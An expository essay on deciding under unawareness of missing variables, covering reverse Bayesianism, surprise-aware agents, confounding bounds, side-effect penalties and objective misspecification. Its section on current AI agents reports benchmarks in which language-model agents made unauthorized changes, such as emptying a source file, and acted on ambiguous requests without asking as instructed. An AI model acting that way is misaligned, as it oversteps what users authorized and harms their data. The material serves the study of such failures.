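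The rule follows from assumptions about choices. The main one is that a discovery should not change how an agent ranks two actions whose results differ only in situations the agent had already considered.

Karni and Vierø define a state as a complete list of what each action would lead to, so two actions with two possible outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine, and some probability moves from the four old states to the five new ones. Discovering a third action instead splits each old state in two and divides its probability between the parts. An agent can also discover a new link between a known action and a known outcome. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever,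 but their model lacked the mechanism connecting them.

### Cases where the old ratios should change

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the rule fails when the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between old ones. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning your birthday party. The affair should then become less likely relative to friendship.

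Hidden confounders create the same problem. If the hospital's agent thinks the treatment is nine times as likely to help as to harm and then learns about severity, it should lower that ratio, because severity could explain the apparent benefit.

One response separates the discovery from what the agent learns from it. In Evan Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), an agent's beliefs can reflect both an expansion of awareness, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities, and ordinary Bayesian updating, which can change those ratios. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Steele and Stefánsson find the two-step account artificial, because the agent observes nothing between the steps that would justify the further change.

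The hospital's agent could avoid the question by adding severity to its models and recalculating their probabilities from the original records. But confounding and a real benefit explain those records equally well, so the result would depend on the new models' prior probabilities, which reverse Bayesianism does not provide.

Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* gives two examples that make a general repair look difficult. In one, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realize there might be another tenant. It seems reasonable to take some probability from both, leaving perhaps 0.4 for each and 0.2 for the other tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

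In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion and Stonehenge should split the other 0.5. If you took probability equally from heads and the lion, as you did from the landlord and Bob, you would conclude that a fair coin is more likely to land tails.

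Before the discoveries, the two cases have the same probabilities and the same logical structure, so a rule that uses only those features cannot give the right answer in both. Steele and Stefánsson had proposed keeping the ratio only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, but their definition of relevance gives the wrong answer for the coin. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that a theory must describe how the agent's set of possibilities changes before it specifies how to extend the agent's beliefs. A causal model might help with this by showing that the engraving does not affect how the coin lands, whereas another tenant is one more person who could be singing.

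### Observations that no model explains

An agent must be alerted to a missing variable before it can add it. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study when an agent's own actions alert it to a missing variable. Their agent assigns probabilities to one or more causal models. In each period, it sets some variables, observes others and receives a utility. It then discards every model that gave zero probability to what it observed and updates the probabilities of the rest by Bayes' rule.

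If no model survives, the agent's new beliefs are given by a *conditional probability system*, which specifies what it would believe after any observation, including those it had considered impossible. The agent does not know these fallback beliefs in advance; they are the analyst's description of how it would react. In one special case, the agent believes a single model at a time and replaces that model when it fails. Halpern and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people learn causal relationships this way.

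An agent is in a *steady state* if its action is the best one given its beliefs and the results of that action never change those beliefs. It then repeats the action indefinitely, whether or not its beliefs are true.

The cobra bounty shows how an action can expose a missing variable. In the version that Halpern and colleagues tell, a governor in colonial India pays for dead cobras, and local people start breeding them. Many of the snakes escape. The paper gives the snake population a level of 0, 1 or 2:

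snakes = 1 − hunting + 2 × breeding

The governor loses 2 units of utility for each level of snakes and 1 for paying the bounty. The governor's model leaves out breeding, so it predicts that a bounty will lead to hunting and reduce the snake level to 0, for a utility of −1. Without a bounty, the level stays at 1 and the utility is −2. The governor therefore introduces the bounty, but it causes both hunting and breeding, so the level rises to 2 and the utility is −5. The governor's model cannot explain this result, so the governor adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

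This recovery depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the governor's fallback belief is the true model, although a real governor would have to think of breeding or hear about it. The second is that withdrawing the bounty returns the population to its earlier level, although escaped snakes would go on reproducing.

In the paper's other main example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun will not rise otherwise. The tribe's model and the true model both predict a sunrise after the ritual, so only skipping it would reveal the error. The tribe expects a value of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it, and because it is certain of its model, it sees no value in an experiment. The tribe is in a steady state and will never correct its belief. The hospital's agent is in a similar position once it treats everyone.

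Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if nothing happens by chance and the true model is among those the agent could come to consider. This is because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. The steady state can still be mistaken, as the dawn ritual shows.

When outcomes involve chance, the agent may never settle on one model. Suppose it can press a left or a right button. One of its models predicts that the right button works 75% of the time and the left 50%, and the other predicts the reverse. Both buttons actually work half the time. If the agent presses the right button for long enough, the results favour the model in which the left is better, so it switches. The left button then also works half the time, which favours the other model, and the agent switches back. It keeps switching forever because no sequence of successes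 and failures can rule out either model.

The hospital's agent has the same weakness. Under its model, 550 recoveries among 1,000 treated patients are extremely unlikely but not impossible, so an agent that abandons a model only after an impossible observation would keep this one.

### A probability and a value for surprise

So far, the agent acts as though its current models were complete, even if it has had to replace them many times. Halpern and colleagues also describe an *introspectively unaware* agent, which expects that it may be missing something but cannot say what. It uses two additional quantities. ξ(a) is the probability that action a will produce an observation that no current model explains, and v* is the agent's best guess at the value of everything that follows such a surprise. The value of an action is then

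Val*(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × [expected utility of a + δ × expected value of continuing]

where δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The agent also updates ξ after each observation.

For a single period, the last term drops out. Suppose the governor sets v* at −5 and sees no chance of surprise from doing nothing. The bounty is worth

ξ × (−5) + (1 − ξ) × (−1) = −1 − 4ξ

and doing nothing is worth −2. The governor should therefore reject the bounty if ξ is above 0.25. The threshold depends heavily on v*:

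| Value of a surprise (v*) | Chance of surprise above which the governor should do nothing |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.25 |
| −11 | 0.10 |
| −101 | 0.01 |

If v* is −2 or higher, no chance of surprise is large enough to rule out the bounty. The −5 comes from hindsight, since it is what the bounty actually produced. Doing nothing could also lead to a surprise. If the chance were 0.10, doing nothing would be worth −2.3, and the threshold for the bounty would rise to 0.325.

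Using a single value, v*, for all surprises also prevents an agent from being both cautious about bounties and curious about rituals. The tribe expects 9 from its ritual and 0 from skipping it, so in one period it would skip the ritual only if ξ × v* exceeded 9. This requires a large positive v*, while the governor needs a negative one to avoid the bounty. An agent could use a different v* for each action, but it would then have to estimate many more values.

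### Where the numbers could come from

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, infer the value of a surprise from an agent's choices. They add an outcome meaning "none of the above" to the agent's list and give it a utility, which they interpret as fear of the unknown or excitement about it. They illustrate this with a choice between an established medicine and a new one that tests show to be more effective, either of which might have unforeseen side effects.

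Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine works 60% of the time and has no unknown side effects. The new one has a 10% chance of an unknown side effect, with utility u, and otherwise works 70% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1u = 0.63 + 0.1u. A doctor who prefers the old medicine must assign u a value below −0.3. This bound is derived from the doctor's preference, so it can't help a doctor who is still choosing.

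In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue that agents can estimate these quantities from evidence, much as they estimate other vague possibilities. A cyclist can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing every kind. Surprises are more likely when a situation is new or complex, or when similar situations have produced them before. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer it in every scenario described so far and still reject it, because past technologies have often disrupted natural and social systems in unforeseen ways. Rejecting it is consistent with maximizing expected utility as long as the calculation includes a category for scenarios nobody has described.

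An agent that estimates ξ from a track record will get different values depending on which cases it counts. In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, and it worked, but Steele and Stefánsson note that other introductions of this kind ended badly. Suppose the governor finds that 3 of 10 earlier pest bounties had effects nobody had considered. That would give a ξ of 0.3, which would rule out the cobra bounty. If the governor instead counts all payment schemes, and 10 of 100 had such effects, ξ would be 0.1, which would allow it.

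*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies an agent that samples objects and forms beliefs about whether the next one will be of a kind it has never seen. This approach suits repeated draws from the same source better than an action nobody has tried. A lack of past surprises can also mislead an agent. For example, the tribe has never had a surprising morning, but only because it always performs the ritual.

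Bounds on effects can sometimes help set v*. The hospital's records show that at least 35% of patients would recover if everyone were treated. Even if the agent assumed that a surprise would be this bad, treating everyone would be worth 0.70 − 0.35ξ, which is better than the current 0.60 unless ξ exceeds about 0.29. But the bound applies only to recovery, so it does not limit the harm from a side effect that the hospital does not record.

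Steele and Stefánsson also propose a consistency test, *Awareness Reflection*. If an agent expects only its awareness to change, its present probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. Suppose you give sunny and cloudy weather a probability of 0.4 each, and leave 0.2 for weather you have not thought of. You expect that identifying the missing possibility will change your probability for sunshine to either 0.6 or 0.2, with equal chances. The average is 0.4, so you pass the test. If the average were 0.3, you should lower your probability now.

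They show that an agent that fails the test would accept a set of bets that each seem fair but together guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to its own future beliefs and expects to remain equally rational. Passing the test does not make the numbers accurate, since a governor could consistently expect ξ to remain far too low.

### When unawareness leaves a choice undecided

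Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone cannot justify assigning precise numbers to what they are unaware of. DiGiovanni concludes that people who judge actions by all their consequences, including those in the far future, often have no grounds for preferring one action to another. The argument first appeared in a series of posts in 2025, and *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates it.

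DiGiovanni represents such uncertainty with an unweighted set of probability distributions. For example, an agent might assign a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 to the claim that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. Under the *maximality rule*, the agent should prefer one action to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

Suppose the governor keeps v* at −5 but can say only that ξ is between 0.1 and 0.4. The bounty is then worth between −1.4 and −2.6, compared with −2 for doing nothing, so the rule ranks neither above the other. This does not make them equally good. If they were, making the bounty cheaper by 0.1 would make it the better choice, but its value would then be between −1.3 and −2.5, which still leaves the two unranked. The rule can sometimes rank the options even when ξ is imprecise. If ξ were between 0.05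 and 0.2, the bounty would be worth at least −1.8, which is better than doing nothing.

DiGiovanni argues that a preference for one action over another is justified only if there is reason to expect that an idealized agent, able to weigh all the consequences, would give the preferred action a higher expected value. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an entry in a 2026 competition for critiques, replies that people can infer this agent's verdict indirectly. For instance, a hospital might trust a treatment because similar ones have worked, even if it can't list every effect. Such evidence is much harder to find for effects on the far future, which is where DiGiovanni's argument is strongest.

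Others suggest that some strategies could still be slightly better than others in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that even this weaker claim does not make sense here. If reasonable values range from well below zero to well above it, the evidence does not justify the weights needed to call their average slightly positive. Steele and Stefánsson's test does not settle the dispute, because it applies only when an agent has a well-defined expectation of its future beliefs, and DiGiovanni denies that people can justify one in these cases.

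Another entry, *A note against the maximality rule*, opposes the decision rule itself. A known difficulty is that a series of permitted choices can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the governor starts with the cheaper bounty, swaps it for no bounty, and later swaps that for the original, more expensive bounty. The rule permits both swaps because it doesn't rank the options in either one, yet the governor ends up paying more for the same scheme. A governor who remembered the earlier option could refuse the last swap, but the rule doesn't require this when applied to one choice at a time.

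## Which kinds of missing variable each method can cover

The six approaches differ in whether they cover hidden confounders, missing outcomes or missing mechanisms, and in whether they can protect an agent against a variable that nobody has named. An agent doesn't need protection against every missing variable, because many do no damage.

### When a missing variable is harmless

According to *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025), a hidden variable acts as noise if it influences only one variable in the model, and is a hidden confounder if it influences two or more.

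A linear model shows why. If an analyst compares treated and untreated patients without recording a hidden factor, the result is, on average:

estimated effect = true effect + (factor's effect on the outcome) × (difference in the factor between the two groups)

In the hospital, the true effect is −0.10. The mild form raises the chance of recovery by 0.50, and mild cases make up 0.80 of treated patients and 0.20 of untreated ones, a difference of 0.60. The estimate is therefore −0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60 = +0.20, which is the apparent benefit in the records. The error is the product 0.50 × 0.60, so it would be zero if either factor were zero. If clinicians had assigned the treatment by coin toss, severity would have influenced only recovery, and the recovery rates in the records would have been correct, at 0.55 for treated patients and 0.65 for untreated ones. When both factors are large, the error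 has no upper limit.

A missing step between an action and its result is usually harmless too. If a treatment works by lowering fever, a model without fever can still give the right effect on recovery. More generally, Evans (2014) proves in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* that replacing a hidden intermediate variable with direct arrows from its causes to its effects, plus a hidden variable that has no causes, does not change which observations the model allows. *Bounding Classical and Quantum Correlations in Bayesian Networks with Quasiprobabilities* (2026) restates another of Evans's results, that a hidden variable with no causes and only one effect can be dropped.

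Noise can still matter if its distribution changes. Suppose a treatment raised the recovery rate by 0.10 in mild cases and lowered it by 0.30 in severe ones. A trial with equal numbers of each would correctly find an average effect of −0.10. If 80% of later patients had mild cases, the effect would be 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.30 = +0.02, and the hospital would be wrong to withhold the treatment.

Lange and Kording add that a model can ignore hidden variables that are effects of everything in it. This is true for predicting the variables in the model, but an agent also has to choose actions. If the treatment damaged some patients' kidneys, the damage would not bias the hospital's estimate of recovery, but even with a perfect estimate, the hospital could make a bad decision by ignoring the damage.

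### What each method covers

In the table, "unnamed" means that a method can protect against a variable nobody has identified.

| Approach | Hidden confounder | Missing outcome | Missing mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust decision making | Once written in | Once written in | Once written in |
| Info-gap theory | Unnamed, up to the error tolerated | No | Unnamed, up to the error tolerated |
| E-values | Unnamed, up to a stated strength | No | No |
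| Causal bounds | Unnamed | No | No |
| Planning for the worst model | If a model or hypothesis allows for it | Only if it follows an unprecedented event | If unprecedented, or if a hypothesis allows for it |
| Expecting surprise | Through an estimate | Through an estimate | Through an estimate |

E-values and causal bounds do not require knowing what the hidden confounder is. Evans shows that a limited number of hidden variables can represent any number of them. When the model contains only treatment and recovery, one hidden common cause is enough, and it can represent severity, income, genes or all three.

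This protection applies only to the recorded outcome. If the treatment damaged the kidneys of one patient in twenty, the hospital's E-value would still be 2.15, and its bounds on recovery would still be 0.35 and 0.85. The hospital could calculate separate bounds for kidney damage only if someone had recorded it.

The bounds also assume that patients who recovered with the treatment would still recover if everyone received it. Suppose an infection causes the illness, and treating everyone breeds a resistant strain that cuts the recovery rate to 0.30, below the lower bound of 0.35 calculated from the records. A randomized trial would remove the confounding but could miss both problems, because it might not check patients' kidneys and might treat too few patients for resistance to spread.

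Info-gap theory handles missing mechanisms better. The hospital's tolerance of 0.10 applies to errors in the recovery forecast, whether they come from a resistant strain or a confounder. No tolerance, however large, covers kidney damage, because kidney damage is not an error in that forecast.

Robust decision making can handle all three gaps once analysts write them into the simulation. They can add confounding as an uncertain factor, kidney damage as a measure of performance and resistance as a relationship. Running the simulation more times does not protect against a gap they have left out.

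Among the agents that plan for the worst model, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needs a complete and correct model among its hypotheses, so at least one hypothesis must include the confounder. Its theorem about unprecedented events also covers harms that nobody has listed, but it does not help with harm that is already routine. If the hospital's treatment has been damaging kidneys for years, treating one more patient is not unprecedented. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that leaves a confounder or mechanism unspecified. However, it measures the worst case by reward, so it ignores outcomes that do not affect the reward.

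An agent that expects surprises can allow for all three gaps without naming any of them, but this depends on its estimates of how likely a surprise is and how bad it would be. Confounding may also never produce an observation the agent counts as a surprise, as with the hospital's 550 recoveries.

### Objectives that leave something out

Missing outcomes have the weakest coverage in the table. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that omitting one can cause unlimited harm. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from rising together. An agent receives an objective that covers only some of the attributes and keeps changing the world to score higher on it.

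In one example, the sum of two attributes, a and b, cannot exceed zero. People's utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), so each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before, and each further unit lost does more harm. The agent's objective is to raise a.

| a (in the objective) | b (left out) | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
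| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The agent's first changes help because a was too low. After that, each change does more harm than good, but the agent's score keeps rising. A person who checked the results early would conclude that the objective was working.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, the possible states of the world that reach any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

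The proof starts with the state that scores highest on the agent's objective among those people would find acceptable. From there, the agent can still raise an included attribute by taking a little from an omitted one. The resulting state scores higher, so it must be unacceptable. An agent that optimizes fully will therefore end up in an unacceptable state whatever method it uses.

Both conditions matter. If people's utility were a + b, moving a unit from b to a would not change their utility. In many real problems, the omitted attribute also has a natural minimum. For example, a hospital cannot damage more kidneys than its patients have, so the loss could be terrible but not infinite.

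Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the agent keeps every omitted attribute constant, so any gain on its objective is a real gain, but it would have to do this even for attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, people regularly revise the objective. Without further assumptions, the best guarantee comes from switching the agent off immediately, because it might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. If the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly, people can steadily improve outcomes by always including the attributes that currently matter most in its objective.

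The second remedy requires people to know how much the omitted attributes matter, so it suits designers who leave out known outcomes because those outcomes are hard to measure or specify, but not designers who are unaware of an outcome.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider objectives that may cover every outcome but only approximate what people want. They calculate a minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a fixed objective must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The minimum is larger when safe outcomes are rare. It is also larger when the agent has little chance of bringing about any particular outcome, because the objective must then identify many alternatives. They suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome could take terabytes and the objective might need to cover millions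 or billions of outcomes.

That estimate depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, safety requires an average of 0.5, and the figure in the formula for optimizing an unrelated objective is 0.01. If the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of achieving any particular outcome, the formula gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Designers could easily supply that much, although it might not be enough. The main theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A second version allows generalization within groups of similar outcomes.

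### Treating the objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it. In their example, Alice designs an objective for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Her objective has no penalty for lava. An objective with a large penalty would have produced the same behaviour in the settings she had in mind, so the robot considers both possible. The method assumes that

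P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(k × true value of the behaviour it produces in the designer's settings)

where k represents how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. The robot uses Bayes' rule to find which true objectives are likely and draws a sample of them. It then chooses a route by its worst score under the sampled objectives.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the new maps were 5% lava. When the robot had an indicator for each terrain, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the objective literally. In a harder version, the robot had 50 noisy measurements of each square and no indicator for lava, but it still avoided lava when its objective used the raw measurements. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot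 that followed the objective literally went wrong when the classifier labelled lava as the target. The other robot found it harder to infer from labels which true objectives were likely.

The method also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. It cannot be expected to work unless the objectives the robot considers include a reasonable approximation of the true one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the method.

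The robot could avoid lava only because lava affected its measurements. Similarly, a hospital agent with access to kidney tests could recognize that its objective did not account for abnormal results. Without those tests, it would have no evidence that it should be cautious.

### Penalties on side effects

Another approach is to penalize an agent for changing its surroundings, whatever the change is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

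task reward − w × deviation from a baseline state

at each step. The weight w should be low enough that an agent making an omelette will break eggs, but high enough that it will walk around a vase instead of knocking it over to save time.

The choice of baseline can create new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. In another simulation, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt, where it will break. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing for one step, and project both cases forward to include delayed effects.

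They also compared ways to measure deviation. Checking only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* measures the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. *Attainable utility*, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures the average change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. In small grid worlds, each measure avoided all three problems when combined with the one-step comparison. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim this is a complete solution.

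These penalties help only when the agent's model represents the outcome that its objective omits. For example, Madapathi's coding agent could not receive a penalty for removing a database constraint if its model had no variable for the constraint.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty by raising its weight after each harm and lowering it after safe actions, so that the rate of harm stays near a chosen target. The method requires someone to recognize each harm when it happens.

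### Side effects in current AI agents

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects in four agents built on language models, using 150 coding tasks. One task was to append one file to another with a script that could be rerun without adding the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm the test checked for.

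Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so these figures do not measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. They do show that stronger agents often make the same mistakes. Each test checks for only one kind of harm, so some of the 37% could have involved other kinds.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test that does not require anyone to predict the harm. For each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized and counted any other change as a violation, apart from minor bookkeeping. Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was about 21% to 22% when the task involved linked items or several tools, and 9.4% when the item was largely isolated.

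The models were most likely to overstep when a request was ambiguous. They acted without asking for clarification in 38.8% of these cases, despite instructions to ask. Without the ambiguous tasks, the proportion of successful runs with unauthorized changes fell to 4.1%. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), training agents on examples of actions to avoid did not teach any of them to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

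Task success was a poor guide to side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Checking changes against a list of permitted ones can catch harms nobody foresaw, if they appear in the tools' records. It also flags harmless help, such as adding a useful note to a related ticket.

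## How large an allowance to make for what is missing

Every method has a setting that determines how much error the agent guards against. At the lowest setting the agent trusts its model completely, and at a high enough one it never departs from current practice. Suppose the hospital will treat everyone only if it still expects to match its present recovery rate of 0.60 after making the allowance. Each method then changes its advice at a particular point:

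| Approach | Setting | Treat everyone if the setting is | Actual value in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust decision making | Strongest confounding tested, as a share of full strength | At most 2/3 | 1 |
| Info-gap theory | Error in the recovery forecast | At most 0.10 | 0.15 |
| E-values | Strength of both links | At most 2.15 | 4 and 2.67 |
| Causal bounds | Λ | At most 5/3 | 4 |
| Pessimistic agent | β | Below 0.9 | None |
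| Expecting surprise | Chance of a surprise that cuts recovery to 0.35 | Below 0.29 | None |

The first four rows give the same boundary in different units. At that boundary, the worst-case recovery rate from treating everyone falls to 0.60. The hospital's real confounding is beyond the boundary in every row, so an accurate setting would prevent the mistake. But a hospital with no confounding could have the same records, and there the same setting would stop the agent from raising recovery from 0.60 to 0.70. The last two settings describe the agent's beliefs and its attitude to risk, so they have no actual value to discover.

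Many researchers make no formal allowance for missing variables. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) found 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that drew causal conclusions without an experiment and clearly described their strategy. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis that went beyond trying different versions of the model.

### Comparing a hidden cause with measured ones

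An analyst who cannot say how strong a hidden confounder is may still be able to argue that it is weaker than something in the data. This is called *benchmarking*. Cinelli and Hazlett developed a version for linear regression that expresses each of the confounder's links as a share of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained. Their *robustness value* is the share of both treatment and outcome that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If f is the estimate's t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, then

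robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Their example is a survey from Darfur, in western Sudan, on whether people injured in attacks on their villages came to favour peace more or less. Injured people were more in favour of peace. The t-value was 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%.

Like an E-value, this number does not show whether such a confounder exists. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore use gender as a benchmark. Within a village, the bombing and raids were largely indiscriminate, except that the attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the strongest influence on who was hurt. A hidden confounder as strong as gender would explain about 1% of the remaining variation in injury and 12% of that in attitudes, and would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. A confounder three times as strong would reduce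 it to 32% and might make the result statistically insignificant.

The obvious way to benchmark, which is to read the measured factor's strength straight from the regression, can mislead even when the comparison is right. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment D with no effect on an outcome Y. A measured factor X and a hidden factor Z were equally strong:

D = X + Z + noise

Y = X + Z + noise

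A regression of Y on D and X gives roughly Y = 0.5D + 0.5X. D has no real effect on Y, and the coefficient of X is half its true value. Among people with the same D, those with a high X tend to have a low Z, which hides part of X's influence. An analyst who used this weakened X as the benchmark would conclude that a hidden factor just like X could lower the estimated effect of D only to 0.31. Cinelli and Hazlett's adjusted bound gives the correct answer, zero.

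Their adjustment either assumes that the hidden factor is unrelated to the measured ones or counts only the part of the hidden factor that the measured ones do not predict. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) argues that the method needs this assumption. The assumption would be doubtful in most hospitals, where severity usually varies with age.

Choosing the benchmark is a bigger problem. Suppose the hospital's records included age, and clinicians treated 60% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. The odds of treatment would be 1.5 for younger patients and 0.67 for older ones, compared with 1 overall. A hidden factor that mattered as much as age would then have a Λ of 1.5, which is low enough for the hospital to approve the harmful policy. Severity actually shifts the odds by a factor of 4, but the hospital couldn't tell from its records that age is a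 poor stand-in for it. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak benchmarks make results look more robust than they are, and they decline to propose a universal threshold. In the Darfur example, the comparison with gender is persuasive only to the extent that people know how the attacks happened.

### Testing the method where the answer is known

An agent can also test its analysis on questions it already knows the answer to. A *negative control* is a pair, such as a drug and a medical event, that researchers believe has no causal link, so any effect the analysis finds is an error. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* mentions a study of flu vaccination that used hospital admissions for injury as a negative control. If vaccinated people had fewer of these admissions, the reason would probably be some other difference between them and unvaccinated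 people, not the vaccine.

Results from only a few negative controls are hard to interpret. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis that used three: a broken arm, concussion and tonsil removal. Two of them were significantly associated with multiple sclerosis. That could mean that the whole study was unsound, that only its smaller effects were, or that both associations were due to chance.

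Schuemie and colleagues instead used 50 negative controls for each study, enough to estimate how large the errors usually are. They repeated four published analyses of bleeding in the stomach and gut. Two compared the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin, and two examined a common class of antidepressants. One of the controls for the blood thinners was ingrowing nails. A sound 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but these did not:

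| Analysis | Intervals containing the true value | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners, no adjustment for differences between patients | 47% | 98% |
| Blood thinners, similar patients matched | 88% | 94% |
| Antidepressants, patients with bleeding compared with others | 30% | 96% |
| Antidepressants, each patient compared with themselves at other times | 60% | 92% |

*Empirical calibration* treats each control's estimate, on a logarithmic scale, as the true effect plus a systematic error plus chance. It fits a bell curve to the systematic errors, then corrects new estimates for the average error and widens their intervals:

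total error = √(sampling error² + spread of systematic errors²)

More records shrink only the first term. In the analysis that compared antidepressant users with others, the average systematic error was 0.32, so the drugs appeared to raise the risk of unrelated conditions by about 38%.

Suppose the hospital ran its analysis on 50 outcomes that the treatment cannot affect, and found errors centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale. The interval for its risk ratio of 1.4 would widen from 1.26–1.55 to 0.93–2.10, and the hospital could no longer rule out harm. The interval would still exclude the true ratio of 0.85, because severity biases the estimate for recovery more than it biases the estimates for the other 50 outcomes.

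Calibration assumes that the error in the question of interest comes from the same distribution as the errors in the controls. Schuemie and colleagues tested this by leaving out each control in turn and predicting its error from the rest, which worked well. But this test compares the controls only with one another, so it can't show whether the question of interest resembles them. To calibrate for real effects, the researchers also made artificial controls by adding simulated cases until the risk was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high. These cases reproduce only the confounding measured in the database, so the method may underestimate the error when a drug does have an effect.

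The allowance also depends on the study's design. In *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, 91% to 96% of the intervals for negative controls contained the true value before calibration, and calibration changed little. An agent would need to test its own method on its own data, because an allowance that suits one analysis could be far too small or too large for another.

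### When a trial checks the records

Hormone therapy after menopause is the standard example of the danger of trusting observational data. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts that a 1998 review of observational studies estimated that women taking oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease that other women had. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial with more than 16,000 women, found 1.29 times the risk. The two results differ by a factor of 1.95. If hidden confounding caused the whole gap, an agent guarding against a similar error would have to allow for its estimate being wrong by a factor of nearly two.

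Later work attributes much of the gap to a different cause, the way the observational studies grouped women. Many earlier analyses had compared time on hormones with time off them, which *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* calls a commonly cited reason for the conflict with the trial. If hormones cause heart attacks soon after women start taking them, a group of established users consists largely of women who have already come through the dangerous period. *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit. It organized the data as a series of imitation trials, each comparing women who started the therapy with eligible women who did not.

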